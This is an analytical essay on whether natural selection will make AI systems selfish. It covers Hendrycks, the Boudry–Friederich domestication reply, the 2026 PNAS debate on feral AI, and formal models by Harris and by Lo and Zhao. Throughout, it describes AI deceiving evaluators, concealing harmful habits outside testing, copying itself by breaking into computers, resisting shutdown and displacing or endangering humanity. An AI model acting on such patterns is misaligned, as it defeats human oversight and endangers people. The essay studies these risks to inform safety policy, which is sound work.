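In evolutionary biology, an organism is selfish if it tends to make more copies of itself at the expense of others, whatever it intends. Hendrycks gives the example of lions that take over a pride and kill the cubs of other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A male that cared for every cub would leave fewer of his own, and his genes would become rarer. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite with no idea what it is doing, gets into an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats both.

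AI could be selfish in the same way. An owner will hate to delete a companion program that imitates a dead relative. People will defend a program that pleads not to be turned off, whether or not it feels anything. Hendrycks also counts as selfish an AI that puts a person out of work by doing their job, and an AI that helps engineers build more powerful but less understandable systems.

This definition of "selfish" is so broad that it also covers a spreadsheet that put a bookkeeper out of work. A broader definition makes it easier to show that selfish AI will spread, but it also makes that conclusion less alarming. Hendrycks says that selfishness in his sense doesn't always involve seeking power or self-preservation. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder counts as selfish in terms of information, because she protects relatives that carry the same genes.

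Cooperation evolves too, and Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind it would protect people. One is kinship. According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c

where r is how closely related the two are, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have an r of ½, so a gene for giving up one offspring spreads if it lets a sibling raise more than two extra. People and AI share no such descent, so r is about zero and no benefit to people is large enough. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) He adds that we are much more closely related to cows than to AI, and that kinship would more likely lead AI systems to favour one another.

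Reciprocity, or helping others in expectation of something back, depends on what people have to offer. Suppose an AI system gives up 1 unit of value to help a person, and half the time the person returns a favour worth 4 units. The system gains 1 unit on average. If it later becomes so capable that the favour is worth only 1 unit to it, it loses 0.5 units on average by helping. Hendrycks compares this to how people treat ravens, with which we rarely cooperate because they have little to give us.

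He also considers the hope that a more intelligent AI would be more moral. This requires that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that the AI acts on them. He thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all three being true. For instance, a utilitarian machine might conclude that it should replace people with happier digital minds.

The arguments from kinship and reciprocity are convincing for an AI that no longer needs people. But today's AI needs people to make its chips, supply its electricity and, above all, copy it. As long as people decide which systems to copy, a system spreads best by being something they want.

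### The same equation, two opposite forecasts

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Hendrycks relies on it but describes it only in words. The usual form is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. Cov, the covariance, measures how strongly having more of the trait goes with leaving more copies. E is the average over the population, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies. A trait becomes more common if those who have it leave more copies than average, or if copying tends to add the trait.

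Let z be 1 for a less constrained AI system and 0 for a more constrained one, so the average of z is the share of less constrained systems. Half the systems start out less constrained. For every copy people make of a more constrained system, they make 1.2 copies of a less constrained one. All the copies are exact, so the second term is zero.

w̄ = (0.5 × 1.2) + (0.5 × 1) = 1.1

Cov(w, z) = (0.5 × 1.2) − (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.05

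Δz̄ = 0.05 / 1.1 ≈ 0.045

If less constrained AI systems start as half the population and their ratio to constrained systems grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation, their share rises to 54.5% after one generation. After ten, the ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, and their share is about 86%. A modest advantage in each generation is therefore enough to transform the population, even at a few generations a year.

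Now suppose that buyers distrust the less constrained systems and copy them at only 0.8 times the rate of the rest. Their share falls to 44.4% after one generation. After ten, the ratio is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11 to 1, and their share is about 10%. Natural selection is as strong as before, but it now works against the systems that Hendrycks worries about.

The second term also matters, because developers don't have to copy a system exactly. If the rate is again 1.2, but developers find one in five of the less constrained copies and retrain them to accept the usual limits, that term becomes (0.5 × 1.2 × −0.2) / 1.1, or about −0.109, and the share falls to 43.6% despite the buyers' preference. If they catch only one copy in twenty, the share still rises and eventually levels off at 70%. In an appendix, Hendrycks states Lewontin's conditions more exactly and assumes that inheritance has no such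 bias, whereas the purpose of safety training is to create one.

So both sides can accept the mathematics. They disagree about what determines the copying rates, and about whether developers can find what needs correcting. (Researchers have since built fuller models, including one of AI systems that design their successors, in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), and one of when selection favours AI that benefits people, in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026).)

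### Bred like dogs

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that anything alarming follows. They point out that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology. In a textbook case, offspring inherit only from their parents and differ from them by small, undirected changes, and nobody plans which ones breed. In AI development, engineers redesign systems in large leaps, and companies borrow ideas from rivals, so a system can inherit from several lineages (as bacteria also do when they swap genes). Most importantly, people with some foresight choose which systems to build and release.

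Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals. The usual test of domestication is whether people control an animal's reproduction. House cats meet it only partly, since most choose their own mates. Dogs meet it more fully, and breeders have selected many breeds for being gentle and obedient. Owners often have dogs that attack people put down, so those dogs leave no more puppies. This process meets Lewontin's definition of natural selection because it involves variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, but it has produced the opposite of selfishness.

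Critics argue that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". They accept that he shows AI will undergo it in a broad sense that includes dog breeding. But his evidence that it produces selfishness comes from lions, flukes and cuckoos, which evolved without anyone choosing which animals bred. His conclusion therefore depends on AI undergoing selection in this narrower sense, which they say he has not shown.

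Hendrycks anticipates this objection in an appendix, where he argues that people who appear to be in charge often have little real choice. The head of an AI company might prefer a safer model, but if a rival's riskier model would take the market, the company will build what sells. He concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". This is a fair description of how many companies make decisions, but it doesn't establish which kind of AI will sell. If customers and regulators reward obedient AI, a company with no choice will have to build obedient AI.

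Boudry and Friederich give two examples of competitive industries that became safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a serious failure can ruin an airline. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed lapses in security at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now among the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even counting the accidents, although critics once predicted that competition would erode reactor safety.

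They admit that AI differs from both planes and reactors. It has far more uses than a reactor, so it can fail in far more ways, and its makers don't fully understand how it works. They reply that breeders have always worked without knowing the mechanism, although this sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. They don't dwell on the difference in who is harmed. A plane crash kills the airline's customers in full public view, whereas an AI that helps its owner deceive a competitor or a tax office harms somebody else, and the owner may be pleased with it.

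Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill while keeping complete control of its reproduction. This concedes more to Hendrycks than it may seem, because much of what he fears, such as companies running ruthless AI managers or armies handing weapons over to software, could happen with AI that people bred on purpose. Boudry and Friederich use the domestication argument to dispute a narrower claim, that AI will develop a drive to survive and dominate that nobody selected for.

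### Could AI fool its breeders?

Unlike a dog being bred, an AI system might know what its developers are selecting for, and if it had goals of its own, it could behave well until it had passed the test. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI with that much awareness would try to subvert its own domestication. But they say the objection is close to circular, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, and selfishness was what the evolutionary argument was meant to explain. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would also have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it, which Boudry and Friederich see no good reason to expect.

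This is right about deliberate deception, but selection can also favour concealment that no system planned. Suppose 100 experimental models have picked up a harmful habit by accident during training. In 80 of them the habit shows openly, and in the other 20 it happens to appear only outside testing. Developers screen the models and remove 90% of the open cases and 10% of the hidden ones. That leaves 8 open cases and 18 hidden ones, so the hidden share of the bad models has risen from 20% to 69%. The screening was still worth doing, because it cut the number of bad models from 100 to 26. But if developers build the next generation from the survivors, the same test will catch a much smaller proportion of the problems.

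Whether this accumulates depends on whether developers improve their tests between generations. They usually do, which gives them an advantage over a farmer who sprays the same pesticide every year. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe through deception without any gradual evolution, and that such a catastrophe would be hardly less serious for its victims.

### Going feral

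Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about feral AI, meaning AI that copies itself outside human control, much as feral animals escape and breed without it. They would expect such systems to seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off if the systems varied and competed for computing power and money over many generations. They borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled jungle where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to make the next robots. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that somebody might deliberately set up such a contest, or that AI might escape through human error.

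They doubt that even feral AI would stay under blind selection for long. A highly intelligent system could plan its own successors, much as people now use medicine and contraception to escape some of the pressures that shaped their ancestors. Even if they are right, this offers little comfort, because people would still have lost control of AI's development, and the systems would be planning their successors for their own purposes.

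### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In the abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. This is similar to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. They say that in ecosystem scenarios, selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

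One of their examples is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody tells the programs what to do, yet parasites evolve that exploit the others, followed by parasites that exploit the parasites. Exploiting others doesn't require intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes the same point with the rabies virus, which has no mind but still manipulates the mammals it infects. The risk could therefore arrive well before superhuman AI.

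Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also think that human control over breeding is less reassuring with AI than with livestock or crops. Farmers have bred cattle for milk and maize for size, traits that don't help either escape human control. Developers breed AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other species. Unless control is perfect, it will also favour AI that can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they propose "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction.

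Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics quickly because an infection can contain billions of them, a few of which may happen to survive the drug. A million identical copies of one AI model contain no variation for selection to work on, so they can't evolve in the same way. But AI may not need chance mutations. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks notes, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, that a language model could work out what abilities it needs to survive, then find the code for them and add it.

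Boudry answered in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and Quillette published another version as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He then condensed it into a letter to PNAS titled "Domesticated, not feral". On intelligence, he points out that chess programs have improved for decades and now beat every grandmaster, yet are no harder to control. This shows that ability doesn't automatically bring a wish to escape. It shows less about AI agents, because nobody trains a chess program to persuade people or to find its way round a locked computer system.

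Müller and his co-authors objected that nobody centrally controls AI breeding. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights) and adapt it. Some will select for obedience, but others for addictiveness or skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made their own choices and produced many different breeds instead of one dangerous one. If somebody breeds AI for crime, the harm comes from that person's intentions, as it does with cigarettes. He is probably right that varied breeders make it less likely that all AI will turn out alike. But a single line of AI that learned to copy itself would be enough to cause trouble, and having more careless breeders makes that more likely.

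Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that do best, as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry notes that the versions compete on standard programming tests that people chose, which makes this breeding. He says current models are bred too, because developers retrain a model that behaves deceptively, so deception lowers its fitness. In terms of the Price equation, he is claiming that the copying rate for bad behaviour is below 1 and that the correction term is also negative. Recent Claude models no longer blackmail people in Anthropic's original test, which supports his claim for behaviour that developers can see.

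Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose, but he doesn't think it would end the world. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with security software for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects people to use obedient AI to hunt down feral AI. This resembles one of Hendrycks's own proposals, a coalition of AI systems that restrains any member trying to seize power. Hendrycks warns that such a coalition fails if one system is stronger than all the others combined, or if its members turn on people together.

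The comparison with parasites is the weakest part of Boudry's case. A parasite that kills every host usually dies with them, but feral AI would share that risk only while it needed people to keep the power on. After that it would be more like a competing species, and competitors do drive each other extinct. Boudry himself mentions the large animals that early humans wiped out. He attributes their extinction to the gap in intelligence between the hunters and their prey, and says that feral AI would face domesticated AI instead. That is a reasonable hope, but human survival would then depend on the loyalty and strength of the domesticated systems.

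Müller, Steels and Szathmáry followed up their PNAS paper in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They argue that breeding can go wrong even under full human control, because developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests easily miss rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has about a 99% chance of finding nothing. They add that researchers have already shown AI systems copying themselves, sometimes by breaking into other computers. They don't claim that evolution produced this ability, only that it could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Since some experts think civilisation could collapse, they want regulation to start from the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

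Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that this kind of caution can also do harm. In 2021 Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused many more clots than the vaccine. He grants that a risk of irreversible catastrophe might justify an exception. He also denies that language models really deceive anyone. A moth whose wings mimic something else leaves more offspring when the trick works, but a language model in use gains no such benefit from being believed. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly argues that organisms must constantly maintain themselves or die, whereas language models produce things for others and have no drive of their own.

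Both points describe today's models reasonably well, but they don't settle the dispute with Müller and colleagues, who worry about systems that would have such a stake because they copied themselves. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents, which is nearly the same policy that Müller and colleagues want. The two sides differ mainly on how close such agents are to evolving in the wild, and neither offers a way to measure that.

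In a second letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators check an AI system for five properties: whether it can start new copies of itself; whether changes to its memory, tools or instructions last; whether it can make such changes itself; whether something rewards some versions over others; and whether it can reach outside resources such as rented computers. Many ordinary AI agents already have several of these. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions, rewrites its own instructions and uses the internet has three, and its customers may add a fourth by keeping the versions they like. It normally can't start and pay for copies without a person's approval, and Rana and Singh would forbid developers to let an AI system acquire computing power or deploy itself unsupervised.

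## What do mathematical models of AI evolution say about human survival?

The Price equation does not determine which AI systems people will copy most, and Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about this. Two models from 2026 start from more basic assumptions about who controls the computers and who repairs AI systems when they fail. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so neither model is a forecast. They are useful for working out what conditions human survival would require and how those conditions might gradually be lost.

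### AI systems that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, builds on Boudry and Friederich's point that AI designs change in large leaps. Later mutations in DNA can reverse earlier ones, but an AI system that designs its own successor might produce one that has little in common with it. Harris therefore models AI evolution as a tree in which each point is a program, each branch leads to a successor that the program might design, and no branch leads back. The tree can grow very large, because the number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte of memory is about 2.4 trillion digits long, although nearly all of those programs would crash.

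The programs determine which successors they propose, and people decide how much computing power to give each program's successors. That allocation is the program's fitness. People are in the position of a dog breeder who can't choose what the puppies will be like but can choose which ones to raise. In symbols, the amount of a new program in the next generation is

y(child) = y(parent) × f(parent) × Q(child, parent)

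where y is the amount of a program that is running, f is its fitness and Q is the probability that the parent designs that particular child.

Average fitness can fall over time when AI systems design their own successors. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher proved that it can't fall if all offspring are exact copies of their parents, because the fitter variants become more common. Self-designing systems don't make exact copies, so his proof doesn't apply to them. Suppose each system designs only one successor, slightly worse than itself. People can run that successor or run nothing, so fitness falls in every generation. It would be odd for a clever system to do this, but Harris points out that a worse successor might be a necessary step towards a much better one later.

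A program's own fitness is therefore a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After ten generations, A's lineage is 3 times its original size and B's is 58 times. Harris captures this with the *lineage exponent*, which is the average growth factor per generation over the very long run:

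g = limit of (F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₜ)^(1/t) as t grows

Here Fₜ is the average fitness of the lineage's members in generation t. The exponent is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's whole lineage. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent drops below the original program's will shrink to a negligible share of the population, even if it does well for a while.

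Harris guarantees that fitness rises by adding what he calls a locking condition. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only makes more locked copies of itself. A company that always kept some of its computers running an unchanged version of each model would come close to this. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness then approaches the highest value that any program can reach, and almost all programs end up close to it, because a good design can no longer be lost. For example, if the locked copies of the best program double each generation while everything else grows by a factor of 1.5, they go from 5% of the population to 94% in 20 generations.

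The guarantee is much weaker without locking. If each program has a chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, long-run growth can't fall below η times the maximum fitness. With a 10% chance and a maximum of 10, that floor is 1, which means no growth. If fitness has no upper limit, a much fitter new program can have so many offspring that they outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and most of those offspring may be useless. Useless programs can then remain a large share of the population, however high the average fitness climbs.

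### When deceiving people pays

Harris's model doesn't include a human population, so it can't show directly whether people would survive. It does show that high fitness doesn't guarantee that programs will be useful or safe. If a program's expected usefulness varies smoothly with its fitness and can't be infinitely good or bad, total usefulness settles at the level that goes with maximum fitness, which might be excellent or terrible. And if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, even a nearly perfect population may not be safe. For example, if one program in a million is that dangerous and a billion are running, a thousand of them could each cause a catastrophe.

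Harris then supposes that people give a program computing power partly because it is useful and partly because it has deceived them:

f = f(ability) + f(deception)

If ability can contribute at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 3, the maximum fitness is 13, and a population can approach it only by approaching both limits. Under the locking condition, selection therefore maximises ability and deception together. This assumes that deception never interferes with ability, that the two evolve independently and that fooling evaluators increases fitness. If evaluators usually catch deceivers, selection favours honesty under the same mathematics, and Boudry thinks this is the case for current AI models.

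There is some evidence that AI agents can benefit from deception. *Evolving Deception* (Ying et al., 2026) set up 50 scenarios in which two language-model agents bid for a client's contract, each with private information about its true abilities, costs and timelines. The agents could rewrite their own instructions, and they came to misrepresent what they could do and won more contracts as a result. Each agent was improving itself, so the study did not test selection among many agents, but it does suggest that a client who judges bids by how they sound will reward the wrong bidder.

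Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling people. An experiment with evolving agents shows a limit to this advice. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 agents, all running on the same Claude model with different written instructions. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using an altered version of a successful agent's instructions. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds in a market that fined wrong answers. It fell from 37% to 10% in a market that charged for output length and ignored mistakes, because agents that wrote out less of their working cost less to run and were more often wrong.

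The agents in the experiment couldn't have been cheating, because Pilgrim and colleagues never told them about the prices and gave them no feedback. Rewriting the instructions may have affected accuracy on its own, since accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% when the researchers replaced agents at random, but that rise could be chance. Selection still explains why the two markets ended up so far apart. Both markets used objective criteria, which can remove the reward for fooling people, though selection can still ruin any quality the criteria don't measure.

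### Helping people as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, includes a human population in its model. Lo and Zhao start from Butler's conjecture that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. They find that dependence alone isn't enough to produce this kindness. Suppose helpful AI makes society richer, and a richer society builds more computers for every AI system. Unhelpful lineages then gain as much as helpful ones, without giving up anything to help people. Helpfulness can spread only if helpful lineages gain something their rivals don't.

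Lo and Zhao suggest that the need for repair could make helping people an advantage for an AI lineage. Copies of the same model share weights, chips and data centres, so a single fault, power failure or ordered shutdown can hit all of them at once. If people restore the copies that have been useful to them and neglect the rest, helping people works like insurance, because the lineage grows somewhat more slowly in normal times but is restored after a disaster.

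In research on animal behaviour, Thomas Brennan and Lo showed in 2011 that when a whole population faces the same risk, selection can favour behaviour that is worse for each individual. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to AI in a simple model. In 80% of generations, only copies that complete a task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only copies that follow a rule of conduct do. A copy that always does the task has the best chance of reproducing. But if every copy does that, the lineage dies out in the first generation where only rule-followers can reproduce. The lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, even though the average copy then reproduces only 68% of the time.

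Failures in the repair model needn't be total. In an example with invented numbers, self-directed copies put all their resources into their own growth and double in a normal generation, while helpful copies multiply by 1.5. Each generation has a 20% chance of a shock that cuts self-directed copies to a tenth of their number, while the number of helpful copies stays the same because people restore them.

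| Lineage | Normal generation | Shock | Simple average | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | 2 | 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.10 |
| All helpful | 1.5 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 71% helpful | 1.64 | 0.74 | 1.46 | 1.40 |

The self-directed lineage has the highest simple average growth, but growth compounds, so one very bad generation cancels the gains from several good ones. Over five generations with one shock, the self-directed lineage grows to 2⁴ × 0.1 = 1.6 times its original size, while the helpful one grows to 1.5⁴ × 1 ≈ 5.1 times.

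A mixture does slightly better than either. If a share f of the copies is helpful, the lineage multiplies by 2 − 0.5f in a normal generation and by 0.1 + 0.9f in a shock. Long-run growth depends on the expected logarithm of these factors, because logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition:

G(f) = 0.8 × log(2 − 0.5f) + 0.2 × log(0.1 + 0.9f)

This is highest when f is about 0.71. Lineages with roughly this mix outgrow the others, even if no copy cares about people or plans for disasters.

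The result depends on the copies failing together. If each copy had a separate 20% chance of failure, the lineage would grow at the simple average, and self-directed copies would grow faster, averaging 1.62 against 1.40 for helpful ones. A mixture also requires copies to act independently. If all the copies in a lineage always behaved alike, the lineage would be entirely helpful or entirely self-directed, and with these numbers it would be helpful.

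If self-directed copies learn to repair themselves and come out of a shock at 0.8, while helpful copies still come out at 1, the best share of helpful copies is zero, because helping gives up 0.5 in normal times to gain only 0.2 in a shock. The best share would already be zero if self-directed copies came out of a shock at 0.5. If human repair instead still added 0.9 to what the copies could do for themselves, helpful copies would come out at 1.7 and their best share would be about 9%.

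### When the insurance stops paying

The general formula uses p for the chance of a shock and c for the fraction of normal growth that helping costs. Human repair adds h_H to a copy's growth factor in a shock, and the lineage can restore h_A without people. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, and r stands for 2s − 1. If people offer repair but no other reward, the best helpful share is

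f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

with negative results counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is the loss from people repairing self-directed copies by mistake, and the third is the loss from AI being able to repair itself. The example has p = 0.2, c = 0.25, s = 1, h_A = 0.1 and h_H = 0.9, which gives 0.8 − 0 − 0.089 = 0.711, as before.

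Selection favours some helpfulness only if people choose accurately enough whom to repair:

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

An equivalent condition limits how well AI can repair itself compared with what people can do for it:

h_A/h_H < rp/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In the example, people must be more than 70% accurate, and at 90% accuracy the best helpful share falls from 71% to 59%. A shock every five generations is a generous assumption. Lo and Zhao also consider a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% cost of helping, which limit the helpful share to at most 20%. In that case, people must be about 86% accurate even if AI can't repair itself at all. If people are perfectly accurate, helpfulness still disappears once AI can do for itself about a fifth of what they do for it. AI could therefore lose this reason for helping people while still depending on them.

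AI might become less dependent on people in two ways. A lineage could develop its own repair systems. Selection favours helping people only as long as this gives more protection than self-repair for each unit of growth given up. After that, it favours self-repair alone. The other way requires no new technology. If people can carry out only a fixed amount of repair, each copy gets less as the AI population grows. In the example, the best helpful share reaches zero once there are nine times as many copies. This assumes that repair is like a mechanic's time, which only one customer can have at once. But a software patch can fix a million copies as easily as one, and Lo and Zhao treat repair that way in another part of their paper.

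These thresholds all rest on the assumption that people give AI nothing in normal times. Today, however, people pay for useful AI, and companies run more copies of whatever sells. Lo and Zhao show that if such rewards are large enough and go mostly to helpful copies, selection favours a completely helpful lineage even when shocks are rare. This is the most hopeful result in the paper, but the rewards have to go to AI that is good for people in general, and a customer might pay for an AI system that helps him cheat everyone else.

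Punishment is less reliable. Suppose that helping people reduces an AI lineage's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15% and escaping human control reduces it by 20%, and that people misjudge one system in ten. Lo and Zhao find that real helpfulness wins only if the penalty for apparent self-direction cuts copying by between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, ignoring people is the better strategy, and above it, pretending is, because helpful systems are sometimes penalised by mistake while pretenders never are. Advantageous deception is also favoured in Harris's model, but in Lo and Zhao's, stricter punishment can make the problem worse. The upper limit assumes that pretending always works, and better tests would raise it.

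Good behaviour might also fade once people lose control over how AIs are copied. If fully helpful AIs produce 5% fewer copies per generation than self-directed ones, and people repair both kinds equally, the ratio of helpful to self-directed AIs falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 generations, or roughly 25 to 30 years.

### Who would do the checking?

Working out which AI systems deserve repair takes effort from the people who do it, while everyone benefits from the better-behaved AI. Lo and Zhao model two hereditary types of human, one that does this checking and one that doesn't. If the benefits are shared equally, the checkers leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear, and the AI lineages then gain nothing by helping. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, the result can depend on how many there are at the start. When there are too few, AI doesn't help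 and checking isn't worth the effort. Above a critical number, checking makes AI more helpful, which makes checking more worthwhile.

Free-riding is a real danger, but the model's account of it is the least convincing part. Even if a habit of evaluating software were hereditary, it would take many human lifetimes to breed it out. People can also fund evaluation through taxes, as they do meat inspection, without relying on an inherited habit. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. The argument is more plausible for countries or companies, each of which would prefer the others to pay for testing AI.

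### How much help would people need?

Selection in this model favours the amount of help that is best for the AI lineage, which may be too little to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao write human population growth as

human growth = a + L × [f × b − (1 − f) × d]

where a is growth without AI, b is the benefit from helpful AI activity and d is the harm from self-directed activity. L is the strength of AI's influence on people, and it rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to them. If L has no upper limit, people need a helpful share of at least

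f_req = d/(b + d)

If L has no limit and help and harm are equally strong, at least half of AI activity must be helpful. If self-directed activity does four times as much harm as helpful activity does good, the required share is 80%, and the 71% in the example would not save humanity. If only 20% of the activity is helpful, as in the example with rare shocks, the good must be at least four times as strong as the harm. If L does have a limit, normal human growth can make up for some of the harm, and the required share is lower.

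In the model, too little help from AI leads to human extinction only if the AI population can also outgrow the human one without repairs by humans. If both conditions hold, the number of people falls towards zero, even though the AI lineages always give them some help.

Lo and Zhao also tested how often the helpful share would be large enough, using 400,000 random combinations of values. Even assuming that AI couldn't repair itself, it was large enough in only 2.4% of them. Making the ranges for shocks, costs, accuracy and the required share all more favourable raised that to 99.7%. With the original ranges, adding a reward worth 20% of normal growth raised it from 2.4% to 36.4%. The ranges are guesses, so these figures are not probabilities of survival, but they show how much the gloomy result depends on several unfavourable assumptions holding together.

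The outcome changes if AI depends entirely on people for repair. A shrinking human population can repair less AI, so each shock destroys more of it. The remaining AI does less harm, and people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population then can't decline permanently to zero, even if most AI activity is harmful. The proof requires a limit on AI's influence over people. It also assumes that the human population can shrink to any fraction of its size and grow back, whereas a few dozen scattered survivors might never recover. And it assumes that the harm builds up gradually, so it doesn't cover an AI system that kills everyone in a week and eventually fails for lack of repair.

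If AI can repair itself to some extent, human survival can depend on luck. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, humanity reached safety within ten human generations 52% of the time. In one successful run, five shocks to AI in the first human generation slowed its growth while people built up their capacity to repair it. In one failed run, AI suffered only one shock and became too influential before it became helpful enough. Early breakdowns of AI could therefore help humanity survive.

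### What neither model includes

Harris leaves out communication and alliances between AI systems, and his programs can't merge their code or change how they design successors in response to what people do. Lo and Zhao leave out AI systems that plan ahead or try to influence the people judging them. They also mostly assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. When they simulated this adjustment for three cases after human control ended, it typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or at least 300 years at the rate they assume. Human decisions about AI would probably change many times before this kind of selection finished.

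AI that directs its own improvement could change much faster than AI shaped by ordinary selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares ordinary selection with a process in which AI systems produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. The second process is faster when learning works well enough, and testing more variants speeds it up further. But if the test measures the wrong thing, testing more variants brings the wrong behaviour sooner, even as the scores keep improving. Natural selection might eventually correct the mistake, but perhaps too slowly to help.

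Neither model includes a deliberate attack on humanity. In Harris's model, people control the computing power throughout, and nothing can take it from them. In the repair model, people die out because harmful AI activity pushes their population growth below zero. Lo and Zhao don't specify whether the decline would come from hunger, pollution, war or fewer births.

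## Could people be displaced without any attack?

People could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. If AI takes over the work, that reason disappears, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

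People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also just by being needed. A woman can buy a coffee because somebody needs her work and pays her a wage, though nobody designed this arrangement to look after her. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the influence that comes from being needed because no society has ever been without it.

### Work, taxes and attention

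Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so people do the work and also decide most of what it produces through what they buy. Once AI is good enough, firms will have strong reasons to replace workers with it, since they can copy it, run it all night and pay no minimum wage or payroll tax. The switch can start early, because if students expect AI to take over translation, fewer of them will train as translators, and firms will then need the AI more. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

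States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed rulers to share power. A government that wants skilled workers has to educate them, and one that wants a loyal army can't mistreat soldiers' families. Even a dictator depends on police who might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could supply the revenue, surveillance and force instead. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean.

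Culture has depended on people to spread it, so a sect that ruins its members' lives tends to shrink, which limits the damage a bad idea can do. That limit weakens if AI systems write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, which ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce a similar personality in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

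### How one loss leads to another

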